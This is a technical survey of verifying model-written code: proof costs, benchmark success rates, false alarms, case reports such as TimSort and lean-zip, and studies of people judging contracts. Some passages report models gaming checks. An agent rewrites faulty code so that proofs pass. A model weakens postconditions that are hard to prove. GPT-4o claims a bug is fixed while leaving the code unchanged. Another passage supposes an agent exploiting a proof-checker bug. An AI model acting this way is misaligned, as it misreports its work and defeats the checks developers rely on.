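An E-ACSL program stops at the first violation unless the user configures it otherwise. In a live service, stopping can mean lost requests, a restart, and another stop when a client sends the same input again. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the alarms are real. Let p be the share of alarms that are real, H the harm from continuing after a real violation, and D the cost of stopping. Stopping pays if:

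p × H > D

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, at most ten of 94 failing model-written postconditions pointed to a possible problem. At that rate, stopping the program at every failure is worthwhile only if continuing after a real violation does more than nine times as much harm as stopping. That may be true of a payment system, but it probably isn't true of a weather page.

False alarms can also make it impractical to stop a program automatically at every violation. If FlyCatcher's 169 false alarms in ZooKeeper were spread evenly over five minutes, a service that stopped at each one would run for less than two seconds at a time. A team could instead log violations, or reject only the request that caused one, but both options let other work continue in a state that may already be wrong.

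### Removing checks that a proof covers

A static checker can make some slow runtime checks unnecessary. *StaRVOOrS* (Ahrendt, Pace and Schneider, 2016) combines KeY, a deductive verifier for Java, with LARVA, a tool that generates runtime monitors. KeY first tries to prove each postcondition automatically, without loop invariants from a programmer. If the proof succeeds, StaRVOOrS drops the runtime check. If the proof covers only some paths through the method, StaRVOOrS narrows the check's precondition to the inputs that take the unproved paths.

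For example, a prover without a loop invariant can still verify `largest` for a list of one element, because the loop never runs. The runtime check would then apply only when `len(a) > 1`. This saves almost no checking time, but a proof that covers the path most calls take saves a lot.

StaRVOOrS leaves rules about the order of events to the monitor. In one example, a coffee machine must not start a second cup or clean its filter while it is brewing. A monitor can enforce this with little overhead by recording whether the machine is busy, whereas checking a property of a large array on every call is slow. Ahrendt and colleagues tried the tool on Mondex, an electronic purse that researchers use as a verification benchmark, and found monitoring up to 800 times faster than with runtime checking alone. This is the best result on one program, so it is weak evidence of the typical speedup.

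Dropping a runtime check once it has been proved also removes protection against false assumptions in the proof. If a tool deleted the check on `bucket` because its proof had succeeded, nothing would report the -8 that the library's faulty `abs` causes. A team would need to keep a runtime check on the value `abs` returns.

### The price of a proof

Solver time depends heavily on which solver is used. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026) had models add contracts to C programs and ran Frama-C's verifier with four solvers. On GPT-5.2's contracts, Alt-Ergo timed out 272 times and CVC4 eight times, although both proved 81% to 82% of the proof obligations on average.

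Using a language model to write proofs can now cost very little. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a system made by their company, Asymptotic, that translates Rust programs and their contracts into Lean. Lean is a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems needed for 1,007 programming-contest problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The whole run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, or less than $2 per problem.

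Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, and no proof needed more than seven checks. These numbers understate how much repair the proofs needed, because the model could test drafts in Lean without limit between official checks.

Serbanuta and colleagues also gave ten of the theorems to nine models at five levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the cheapest setting at which each model proved all ten. The GPT costs are estimated from list prices.

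| Model | Effort | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low | $0.39 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | medium | $0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | medium | $0.94 |
| GPT-6 Sol | medium | $1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low | $1.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | $2.21 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | low | $3.59 |
| GPT-6 Luna | proved at most eight | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | proved none | |

Ten theorems is a small sample, but a second run over all 1,325 supports using cheap models. GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first and proved 1,146, and Opus 5.5 proved the remaining 179. The recorded cost fell to $643, though this excludes some sessions whose usage wasn't recorded. The median time per proof rose from about three minutes to 32.

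Repair can also use many more tokens than starting again. Teuber and Beckert (2025), in *Next Steps in LLM-Supported Java Verification*, compared the two approaches with GPT-4o and KeY. In a repair conversation, the model has to reread all its earlier attempts and their error messages. Suppose the request takes I tokens, each answer O tokens and each error message R tokens. The total for n attempts is:

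starting again each time: n(I + O)

repairing in one conversation: n(I + O) + (O + R) × n(n − 1)/2

If a request is 1,000 tokens and each answer and error message is 500, ten fresh attempts use 15,000 tokens, while ten rounds of repair use 60,000 because each round resends the earlier answers and error messages. GPT-4o did about as well without the error messages as with them, partly because it sometimes got stuck making small changes to a wrong answer. Given 50 attempts, it found 23 of 27 missing loop invariants when it started fresh each time, and 24 when the attempts were split into five conversations of ten rounds.

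GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer systems handle the history of earlier attempts differently. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) sends the model its latest attempt and a running summary of lessons from earlier ones, so the input need not grow with every round. On DafnyBench, a set of Dafny programs with their proof annotations removed, most of the improvement came in the first five rounds. When the model also had to write the code, later rounds kept helping.

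Proofs can also be longer than the code they cover. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026), the verified reference programs averaged 43 lines of C code and 81 lines of contracts and other annotations. VeriFast, a deductive verifier for programs that use pointers, needs instructions about which parts of memory a function may access and when to unfold the definition of a structure such as a linked list. A function that adds an element to the end of a list needed 34 lines of supporting annotations for 16 lines of code.

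The amount of annotation or proof that a program needs varies a lot. The ten programs that Fan and colleagues wrote themselves needed slightly fewer lines of annotation than of code. Opus 5.5 wrote about 150 lines of Lean to prove correct a short Rust function that reverses the digits of an integer. A person doesn't have to read such proofs, since Lean checks every step.

### How often model-written code gets a proof

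Success rates depend on how much the model has to write. *P³* (2026) sorts benchmarks on this basis. DafnyBench requires only proof annotations, AlgoVeri requires code and a proof, and Verina requires code, a proof and a contract.

The best results are now high when the code and contract already exist. The best model in the original DafnyBench study succeeded on about 68% of the programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a rerun in which the best single model succeeded on about 89%, and about 96% were solved by at least one model. Breen and colleagues reached 68.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro on a single attempt and 92.7% with up to 20 attempts.

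VeriContest shows how quickly such figures go out of date. It contains contest problems with Rust code that an online judge has accepted, expert-reviewed contracts and proofs in Verus. In May 2026, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, reported GPT-5.5's success on a first attempt:

| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Write the code from the description | 97.51% |
| Write the contract | 57.16% |
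| Write the proof, given code and contract | 13.82% |
| Write all three | 6.76% |

Multiplying the first three rates gives 7.7%, close to the measured rate for all three tasks together. The proof was the main obstacle. Serbanuta and colleagues quote slightly different rates for the same model, including 5.29% for all three tasks, probably from an earlier version of the benchmark.

By October, Opus 5.5 had proved every problem in Lean. It also used Verus itself to prove 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, so the change of proof language doesn't explain most of the improvement. But GPT-5.5 had only one attempt, while Opus 5.5 could correct its Lean proofs. The Lean result also depends on the translation from Rust. The team ran 19,555 test cases on 105 of the translated programs, and every result matched the Rust program's.

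The October experiment did not repeat the contract-writing task, so it doesn't show how much the rate for all three tasks has risen. If contracts are still wrong on a large share of problems, better proof writing alone won't raise that rate above the share with good contracts.

When a model receives a contract and has to write both the code and its proof, success rates are lower than on DafnyBench. Breen and colleagues translated 250 harder contest problems into Dafny contracts. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% in one attempt. AxDafny solved 56.4% with up to 20 attempts, including 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones. It is unclear from the results whether the AxDafny run used GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because AxDafny had more attempts as well as the verifier's error messages, the gap between the two overall rates doesn't show how much the messages helped.

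Several studies instead give a model finished code and ask for a contract that the verifier will accept. Their success rates are easy to misread, because a weak contract counts as a success. *VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026) tested six models on Java with OpenJML. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 66.7% on the SpecGenBench benchmark, and the best method with a language model reached 36.0% on FormalBench. Houdini, an older tool that uses no language model, reached 86.7% and 54.2% respectively. It generates possible clauses from templates and deletes those the verifier rejects, so it can often end up with a contract that is true but weak.

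*AutoReSpec* (Ayon and Ahmed, 2026) passes each failed contract from a cheaper model to a stronger one, for example from Llama 3 to GPT-4o. OpenJML accepted contracts for 67 of 72 Java programs, but the average success rate over repeated trials was only 58.2%, which is closer to what a user should expect from a single run. The contracts rejected 69.2% of mutants on average, so many planted faults would still have passed.

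Danial and Khan (2026), in *TrustedCode*, had Claude Sonnet 4 translate ten Python functions into the language of the verifier Why3 and write their contracts. Why3 accepted nine within ten tries, but bubble sort remained unproved. Functions with only `if` statements took 1.5 tries on average, those with `for` loops took 4, and those with `while` loops took 5.5. When a postcondition was hard to prove, the model tended to write a simpler one instead, so some of the nine accepted functions may have weak contracts.

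The table puts these results side by side. In the fourth column, "annotations" means loop invariants and other help for the prover.

| Study | Verifier | Model | What the model wrote | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breen and colleagues | Dafny | Gemini 3.1 Pro | annotations | 92.7% of 782 programs |
| Xie and colleagues | Verus | GPT-5.5 | annotations | 13.82% of 1,006 problems, one attempt |
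| Serbanuta and colleagues | Lean | Claude Opus 5.5 | proof | all 1,007 problems |
| Fan and colleagues | VeriFast (C) | three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro best | annotations, sometimes also the contract | 31.4% of attempts on 303 functions |
| Breen and colleagues | Dafny | GPT-5.5 | code and annotations | 11.6% of 250 problems, one attempt |
| Xie and colleagues | Verus | GPT-5.5 | contract, code and annotations | 6.76% of 1,006 problems, one attempt |
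| Danial and Khan | Why3 (Python) | Claude Sonnet 4 | translation, contract and annotations | 9 of 10 functions |
| Misu and colleagues | OpenJML (Java) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | contract and annotations | 66.7% of 120 programs |
| Beg and colleagues | Frama-C (C) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | contract and annotations | about 94% of proof obligations |

Beg and colleagues counted proof obligations instead of whole programs, which makes their rate look higher because a program with nine of its ten obligations proved is still unproved. On average, 83% of obligations were proved for OLMo 3.1 and about 82% for GPT-5.2. For all three models, the results cover at most half of the 355 C programs in the study.

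### When the unproved code is correct

A failed proof is a false alarm if the program satisfies its contract, and a correct refusal if it doesn't. Telling these apart requires a separate source of knowledge about the code.

Every program in DafnyBench had a proof before the researchers removed the annotations, so the 57 programs that Gemini 3.1 Pro could not verify were all correct code left unproved. The programs in VeriContest's proof task are also correct. GPT-5.5 left about 86% of them unproved on its first attempt, and Opus 5.5, working in Lean, left none.

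The VeriFast functions also have verified reference versions, but models changed the behaviour of the code in about 9% of cases, so some failures may involve a fault the model introduced. However, Fan and colleagues traced 94% of the errors they examined to the models' poor knowledge of this kind of verifier, including its syntax and its rules about memory, rather than to faults in the code. Danial and Khan likewise attributed about half of the errors in their study to gaps in knowledge, mainly of Why3's libraries.

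Lahiri (2026) measured both kinds of failure directly in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, using 103 short Python problems, each with a postcondition, a correct solution and a faulty one. A model translated each solution into Dafny and wrote a precondition from its description before seeing the postcondition, so it couldn't adapt the translation or the precondition to make the proof easier. It then wrote the proof without changing either.

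| Model | Correct programs proved (of 103) | Faulty programs proved (of 103) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 | 2 |

GPT-5.6-Sol left 31 correct programs unproved and failed to prove 98 faulty ones. Among its failures, about a quarter were therefore false alarms. But half the programs in this experiment were faulty. With q, a and b as before, for the share of faulty programs and the chances of accepting a faulty or a correct one, the general formula is:

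share of unproved programs that are correct = (1 − q)(1 − b) / ((1 − q)(1 − b) + q(1 − a))

If only 10% of the programs were faulty, a successful proof would lower the chance of a fault to about 0.8%. A failed proof would raise it only to about 26%, so about 74% of the unproved programs would be correct. As models write better code, a failed proof is less likely to indicate a fault.

The stages had to be separate for the proofs to distinguish correct programs from faulty ones. When Lahiri let an agent translate and prove the programs without these restrictions, it proved 98% of both the correct and the faulty programs, often by rewriting the code. Nagini, a verifier for Python, proved none of the programs in its default setup and 2% after an agent added type annotations.

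A model asked to judge the code without a proof accepted only two faulty programs, but it rejected 56 of the 103 correct ones, which is more than the Dafny method left unproved.

Lahiri reduced the uncertainty about failed proofs by using Dafny to try to prove programs wrong. The model proposed an input, and Dafny tried to prove that the program broke its postcondition on that input. This exposed 47 faulty programs but also "refuted" six correct ones. The inputs in those six cases did break the postcondition, but a reasonable reading of the description would exclude them. One was a negative modulus, which the description had not mentioned.

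CBMC, a tool that searches for failures within a fixed number of loop iterations, identified 65 faulty programs and wrongly flagged seven correct ones as faulty. A proof of a fault, or an input that triggers one, is much more useful than a failed proof, although someone may still have to decide whether the contract permits that input.

Other benchmarks support this separation less well or not at all:

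| Benchmark | What a failed proof shows |
|---|---|
| Correct and faulty C programs with model-written contracts | which group the program belongs to is known, but the contract may be wrong; GPT-5.5 left 374 of 500 correct programs unproved |
| Java and C programs with model-written contracts | usually a problem with the contract or annotations, since the code was already there |
| AxDafny's 250 problems | either the code or the proof may be wrong |
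| VeriContest with all three parts generated | the code, contract or proof may be wrong |

In separate tests on VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 97.51% of the problems but a complete verified solution for only 6.76%. If its code was about as good when it also had to write the contract and proof, then it had working code without an acceptable contract and proof on roughly nine problems in ten.

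### Easy to prove, slow to run

An agent that cannot prove a fast program may write a slower one that is easier to prove. Breen and colleagues compiled AxDafny's verified solutions to Python and ran them on the original contest tests. Of 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, 38 passed, 83 ran out of time and six ran out of memory; none failed because of a wrong answer.

Some of the slowness came from Dafny's Python versions of structures such as sets and maps, and the contest's limits are strict. But most of the contracts also set no limit on the number of steps. Adding a step limit would exclude slow solutions, but the model would then have to prove that its code stays within it.

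## Reports from software in use

Benchmark problems are short, and their solutions rarely run outside the experiment. Software in use is larger, depends on operating systems and libraries, and may run for years before an unusual input triggers a fault. Most of the evidence about such software comes from case reports, which people tend to write after finding something striking. Few reports include the number of programs in which the same effort found nothing. The cases below therefore show what kinds of fault each method can find, but not how often.

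### A crash in Java's sorting routine

Java sorts lists of objects with TimSort, which finds stretches of the input that are already in order and merges them. It keeps the lengths of the unmerged stretches in a fixed-size array. To keep this array from overflowing, TimSort relies on the invariant that each length is greater than the next one and greater than the sum of the next two. If the invariant holds, the lengths grow so quickly that 40 places are enough for any Java array.

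Suppose the lengths are 120, 80, 25 and 20, and a stretch of 30 arrives. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, TimSort merges the 25 and the 20:

120, 80, 25, 20, 30 → 120, 80, 45, 30

The code then checks only the last three lengths. It stops merging because 80 is greater than 45 + 30 and 45 is greater than 30. But the invariant fails one place further back, which the code does not check, because 120 is less than 80 + 45.

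Researchers discovered this in 2015 while trying to prove the routine correct with KeY, the deductive verifier for Java. They then built an array of about 67 million elements that made the sort crash. Testers were unlikely to come across such an array, but the five stretches in the example contain only 275 elements. If somebody had tested an array with stretches of those lengths, a runtime check of the whole invariant would have failed. Without the check, the sort returns the right answer for that array and the test passes.

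OpenJDK, the project that develops Java's standard library, had already tried to repair this crash. An earlier bug report included a proposal to either check the invariant further back or enlarge the array, with a warning that "it is not easy to prove how much space would suffice". The developers enlarged the array. After the KeY result they enlarged it again, to 49 places. In the review of that change, OpenJDK's *8072909* (2015), one developer asked whether restoring the invariant had been considered, and another asked where 49 came from and how the developers knew it was big enough.

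The array that Java's TimSort uses to store run lengths was too short. Its size relied on a lemma from the KeY team about the invariant that each run is longer than the next two combined. The lemma says that this invariant can't fail at two neighbouring places. The team had proved it by hand, not with KeY, and *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (2018) gives a counterexample with run lengths of 109, 83, 56, 28 and 27, where 109 is less than 83 + 56 and 83 is less than 56 + 28. The same paper describes an input that needs 50 places in the array. Carine Pivoteau reported the problem, and according to OpenJDK's *Execution error in Java's Timsort*, the developers fixed it in versions 11.0.1 and 12.

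Python's developers, whose version of TimSort had the same fault, restored the invariant instead. The KeY team had verified this repair with its tool. The proof showed that the array could not overflow, but it left out the two long methods that do the merging, so it did not establish that the output is sorted.

Other researchers have used KeY on Java's library with less dramatic results. de Boer, van Eekelen and de Gouw (2019), in *Verifying OpenJDK's LinkedList using KeY*, found that the standard linked list does not handle integer overflow correctly, and verified a corrected version. Schmitt and Ulbrich (2017), in *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, proved that Java's other sorting routine works, although a loop invariant in its source code is false. A runtime check of that invariant could have raised a false alarm. A wrong annotation in correct code is less interesting to report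 than a crash, so there may be many similar results that nobody wrote up.

### Bugs in distributed systems with finished proofs

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that their developers had already verified: IronFleet in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar in Coq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. In each system, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol that keeps the copies consistent. Over more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, writing tests, and running the systems while a tool duplicated and reordered network packets and simulated disk errors.

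| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code between the proved code and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old snapshot of the data before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Contract | 2 | an assertion in a Chapar client repeated the condition of the `if` around it, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover crashed |
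| Protocols | 0 | |

The proofs made false assumptions about the network and the disk. Chapar's proof, for instance, assumed a reliable network, but Chapar's servers sent updates by a method that can deliver a packet twice, so a late duplicate could overwrite newer data. One of the 11 bugs was in code that Coq had generated from a verified program, whose proof did not cover memory use. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a recursive function ran out of memory and crashed another server.

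A bug in IronFleet's build tool could make it report a program as verified when the prover had crashed. The tool read the verifier's first message, which listed no errors, and ignored the next one, which reported the crash. It would then accept any program, including one that asserted "false". This could happen in practice because the IronFleet package contained incompatible library files that made the prover crash.

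IronFleet also had a weak contract. When the network duplicates a request, the server should carry it out only once. The code did this, but the contract did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the program still verified. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not regard it as a bug, and they added a comment to the source. Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that looks for such gaps by making random changes to Dafny code and reporting those that still verify. On three functions, it took averages of 18, 377 and 8,015 tries to find the change that disabled the feature.

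The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence for the proofs, since such protocols are known to be hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues also reviewed a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many users, whereas the verified ones were research prototypes. The prototypes may also have had more faults in their connecting code than finished products would.

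Most of the bugs were in the few hundred lines that connect proved code to the rest of the system, so this is a good place for runtime checks. The researchers tested Verdi's connecting code without the proved part, checking properties assumed in the proof, such as that messages between servers arrive intact. Their full set of tests detects 13 of the 16 bugs, missing the memory bug, one of the tool bugs and the assertion that could never fail.

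### Fuzzing a compression program written by AI agents

Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a program for compressing and unpacking files, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is:

for all data under 1 gigabyte: decompress(compress(data)) = data

This property alone would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method. In April 2026 a programmer tested lean-zip and described the test in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent doing the testing would not learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent, a version of Claude, ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, which executed the program 105.8 million times.

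The agent found two bugs, and a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads an archive's table of contents, and nobody had written proofs for that part. The code read the size of a packed file from the archive and requested that much memory without checking it against the size of the archive. If the listed size was several exabytes, the program crashed.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime system, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, a function in the runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory. When n was at its maximum of 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program then tried to read up to n bytes into a 23-byte space. Lean (2026) fixed this in version 4.29.1, which reports that memory has run out instead. Every proof about a Lean program that used this function had assumed that the runtime was correct.

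The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is only partly due to the proofs, because Lean's type system prevents many such errors in any program. The report is also weak evidence about wrong output, since the fuzzers were searching for crashes and memory errors. An earlier experiment with random testing showed a similar pattern. According to Fonseca and colleagues, it found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, and 11 of those bugs were in CompCert, which has a correctness proof. According to the lean-zip report, CompCert's bugs were not in its verified optimisation passes.

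Proof checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof of a few lines that Lean 4.33.1 accepted. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and the developers have since patched it. A person is unlikely to rely on such a bug by accident, but an agent that tries thousands of proofs until one succeeds might. A second, independent checker is therefore worth having when nobody reads the proofs.

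### A proved model beside the production code

Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing access policies that permit or forbid actions. Its developers maintain two versions of the program that evaluates requests against these policies: the production code in Rust, and a model in Lean about a tenth as long. They have proved properties of the model, for instance that it denies a request whenever any "forbid" policy applies and allows one only if at least one "permit" policy applies.

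These proofs don't directly cover the Rust code, so every night the developers run about 100 million random inputs through both the Lean model and the Rust code and compare the answers. Each test takes about 5 microseconds in Lean and 7 in Rust, so a night's tests need about 20 minutes of computing. The team doesn't release a new version of Cedar until the model, proofs and tests are up to date.

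The comparison is stricter than checking a postcondition, because the Rust code has to give exactly the same answer as the model. It still covers only the inputs that the generator produces. If the model and the Rust code contain the same mistake, the tests pass, and only a theorem that the mistake violates can expose it.

The same arrangement could work for code written by language models. A person would read a short model of what the program should do, and tests would compare that model with a much longer and faster program that nobody had read. This would also help with the slow programs that AxDafny produced, since the proved version would not have to run in production. But if one language model wrote both versions, they would be more likely to share a mistake.

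### Model-written changes that passed the tests

Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, took 212 past changes to eight open-source C projects, most of them bug fixes of a few lines. They gave three models the old file and a description of each change, then replaced the human version with each model's version in a copy of the project. Nobody merged the models' versions into the real projects. The researchers ran a static analyser, then the project's own tests, and then compared every change by hand with the human version.

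Here are the results for GPT-4o, the best of the three models. The tests could not be run for every change, so the two columns have different totals.

| Project | Passed the project's tests | Judged correct by hand |
|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | 56 of 56 | 10 of 75 |
| wolfSSL | 17 of 17 | 3 of 22 |
| Collections-C | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| jansson | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| libhl | 13 of 19 | 11 of 20 |
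| Bison | 5 of 20 | 10 of 24 |
| packcc | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Vsftpd | no tests | 9 of 26 |

In the seven projects with tests, 124 changes passed, but at most 60 of them were correct. In FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing audio and video, at least 46 of the 56 changes that passed were wrong. Many of the original fixes did not include a new test, so a change could pass without removing the bug. Some of GPT-4o's changes had no effect.

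Clang's static analyser had no contracts to check. It looks for general errors such as null pointers and unsafe conversions between types. It reported more unsafe conversions in GPT-4o's code than in the human code (64 against 34), but fewer null pointer errors (18 against 23). Such a tool can report that a change has introduced a common error, but it can't check whether the change does what it was meant to do.

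A contract could have exposed one of the failures. In Collections-C, a hash table compared a key with one that might be null, which could crash the program. GPT-4o returned the function unchanged, along with a statement that the bug was fixed. If the comparison function had a precondition that neither key is null, a static checker that enforced it would reject the unchanged code, because nothing there rules out a null key. A runtime checker would report a violation only if a table already held a null key and another key landed in the same slot.

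The success rates are out of date. GPT-4o dates from 2024, the other two were small models that run on a laptop, and each model had a single attempt without being able to compile or test its work. Current agents would do much better, but a better model doesn't improve a project's tests, and a test suite that accepts a change that does nothing will also accept a subtle mistake.

### What a false alarm costs

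Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, measured false alarms at Tencent. The study covers warnings about null pointers, array bounds and division by zero from an analyser that scans every code change. These are not contract violations, so the false alarm rate does not apply to tools like OpenJML or Dafny, but the time a person takes to deal with a warning is still informative.

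Of 433 warnings from the company's advertising software, 328 (76%) were false. The researchers had discarded many others for lack of context, and they estimate the true share of false warnings at over 90%. A developer reads every warning, and a second person rereads each one the developer dismisses. Five employees estimated that each reading takes about 10 minutes, so a false alarm takes about 20. At that rate, the 433 warnings took about 127 hours to review, or 72 minutes for each real bug. These times are rough because they come from interviews rather than measurements.

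Failed proofs could easily take longer to read, since the reader may have to judge the contract and the invariants as well as the code. Even at 20 minutes each, the 31 correct programs that GPT-5.6-Sol left unproved in Lahiri's experiment would take about ten hours to review. Model fees are small by comparison, often a dollar or two per proof.

One remedy is to use a language model to filter out the false alarms. The best method in the Tencent study combined a model with static analysis and removed 94% to 98% of them, for at most 12 cents per warning. But it also dismissed 12% to 25% of the real bugs, depending on the model.

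Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, tested 200 warnings about Android device drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it dismissed between 11 and 18 of the real bugs, depending on the method. In the researchers' own system, EVIDENT, the model instead writes a small C program that sets up the code around the warning, and Frama-C's value analysis checks whether the error can occur. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the real bugs.

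EVIDENT makes the analyser consider every value that an input's type allows, and checks the model's program for restrictions on those values before accepting the result. This guards against a familiar mistake, in which an assumed precondition excludes the input that causes the fault. In one driver, the code rejects any value above 16 and then uses the value as the limit of a loop. An attacker can supply a large negative number, which passes the check and becomes 17 when the driver shortens it from 64 bits to 32. A model might reasonably restrict the value to between 0 and 16 in the small program it writes, and the analyser would then miss the fault.

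## Studies of people who have to judge the contracts

Someone who never reads the code still has to decide whether its contract is right. Only a few experiments have measured how well people do this. All of them used short programs, and most had fewer than 40 participants.

### Accepting an invalid contract

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and two co-authors (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge ten assertions each. The assertions were postconditions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for the nl2postcond project. The researchers chose one valid and one invalid postcondition for each of 26 short functions. Participants saw the function's description and its code, which they were to treat as correct, and decided whether the postcondition described the function's behaviour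 accurately.

One function, `common`, returns the values that occur in both of two lists, sorted and without repeats. Here are its two postconditions, where `ret` is the result:

```
# valid
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))

# invalid
assert ret == sorted([v for v in l1 if v in l2 and ret.count(v) == 1])
```

For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1]. The second postcondition keeps both copies of 1 from the first list, so it requires [1, 1] and would raise a false alarm. Only 10% of the participants who saw this postcondition rejected it.

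Across all functions, participants recognised 73.9% of the valid postconditions but only 49.0% of the invalid ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Experience with Python or with assertions made no measurable difference.

At these rates, a reader's approval is weak evidence that a postcondition is valid. If 10% of a model's postconditions were invalid, about 7% of those that such readers approved would be invalid, and about 83% of those they rejected would be valid.

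The results varied a lot between functions. The table shows the five functions that the researchers picked for a follow-up study. They picked the first three because those had the most lopsided results.

| Function | Accepted the valid postcondition | Accepted the invalid one |
|---|---|---|
| Common values of two lists | 92% | 90% |
| Whether two strings of brackets can be joined so that they balance | 18% | 18% |
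| Whether any two numbers are closer than a limit | 77% | 82% |
| Whether one of three whole numbers is the sum of the others | 82% | 25% |
| Largest even number in a range | 61% | 40% |

In the first three rows, participants accepted both versions at nearly the same rate, so their answers gave almost no information about which one was valid.

In the follow-up, ten other programmers judged these functions while thinking aloud. They got 39 of 50 answers right (78%), compared with about 56% expected from the survey's rates on the same functions. Having to explain themselves may have made them more careful, though ten people are too few to be sure. Of the 12 answers that relied at least partly on intuition, 7 were wrong.

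The programmers often used a counterexample when they rejected a postcondition (18 of 29 cases), but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. If a postcondition looked right, they rarely searched for an input that would break it. The survey times fit this pattern, with participants who wrongly accepted an invalid postcondition taking 97 seconds on average, compared with 123 for those who rejected it.

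### Approving a weak contract

The experiment did not measure how accurately participants identified weak contracts, which can let a verifier accept a wrong program. Participants only rated how completely each postcondition covered the function's behaviour. For valid postconditions, these ratings rose slightly with the share of faulty programs that the postcondition could detect, with a rank correlation of 0.18 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Kaufman and Murali conclude that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness, but with a correlation this low, their ratings are of little use for deciding whether to trust a particular contract.

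The valid postcondition for `common` is weak, since a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The experiment still counted accepting the postcondition as the right answer, because every correct result satisfies it.

Experts have overlooked the same gap. Lahiri describes a Dafny contract that GPT-4 wrote for the same task. Its first clause requires that if a value is in the result, it is also in both arrays, and its second forbids repeats, but neither requires the result to contain anything. Expert reviewers had labelled the contract "strong" before an automatic test on wrong outputs exposed the gap. Changing "implies" (`==>`) in the first clause to "if and only if" (`<==>`) fixes the contract, because every shared element must then also be in the result.

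The automatic tests found three mislabelled contracts in all, and two others with copy-and-paste inconsistencies. The human reviewers had missed all five. Five cases are too few to estimate how often experts make such mistakes, but they are a reason to distrust studies that only ask people for their opinion of a contract. In *SpecSyn* (2026), for example, people who had studied Frama-C rated contracts for 14 C functions and gave the tool's contracts about the same marks as the reference contracts. The ratings don't show whether the raters would have noticed a missing clause.

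### Explanations in plain language

A model can explain its contract in ordinary language, and Kaufman and Murali expected this to help people judge the contract. Each participant saw some postconditions with a comment and some without. A comment could match its postcondition exactly, be too strict, be too loose, or be too strict in some respects and too loose in others. Even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy, and participants took longer with them (about 115 seconds, against 94 with no comment).

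Comments that left out part of the postcondition seemed to do harm. Accuracy was 54.3% with incomplete comments and 62.7% with no comment, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy with incomplete comments was significantly lower than with exact ones. Participants were more confident with incomplete comments than with none, probably because an incomplete explanation makes a contract look simpler than it is.

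Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Viverra*, found that comments did help crowdworkers with a different task, answering multiple-choice questions about C programs that a model had written. Half of the crowdworkers saw comments stating facts about the program in plain language. Automatic checkers had verified these facts on a version of the program whose loops ran at most five times. Accuracy was higher with the comments on eight of ten questions and the same on the other two. On a question about the order in which a program prints the parts of a network, accuracy was 100% with the comments and 40% without them.

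However, the researchers built each question around one of the verified facts, so the comments came close to giving the answers. The workers also never had to judge whether a fact was right. The two experiments are therefore compatible, since a true statement about a program can help people understand it even if they are bad at recognising a false one. Wu and colleagues warn that a few verified facts may mislead users into thinking the whole program is correct.

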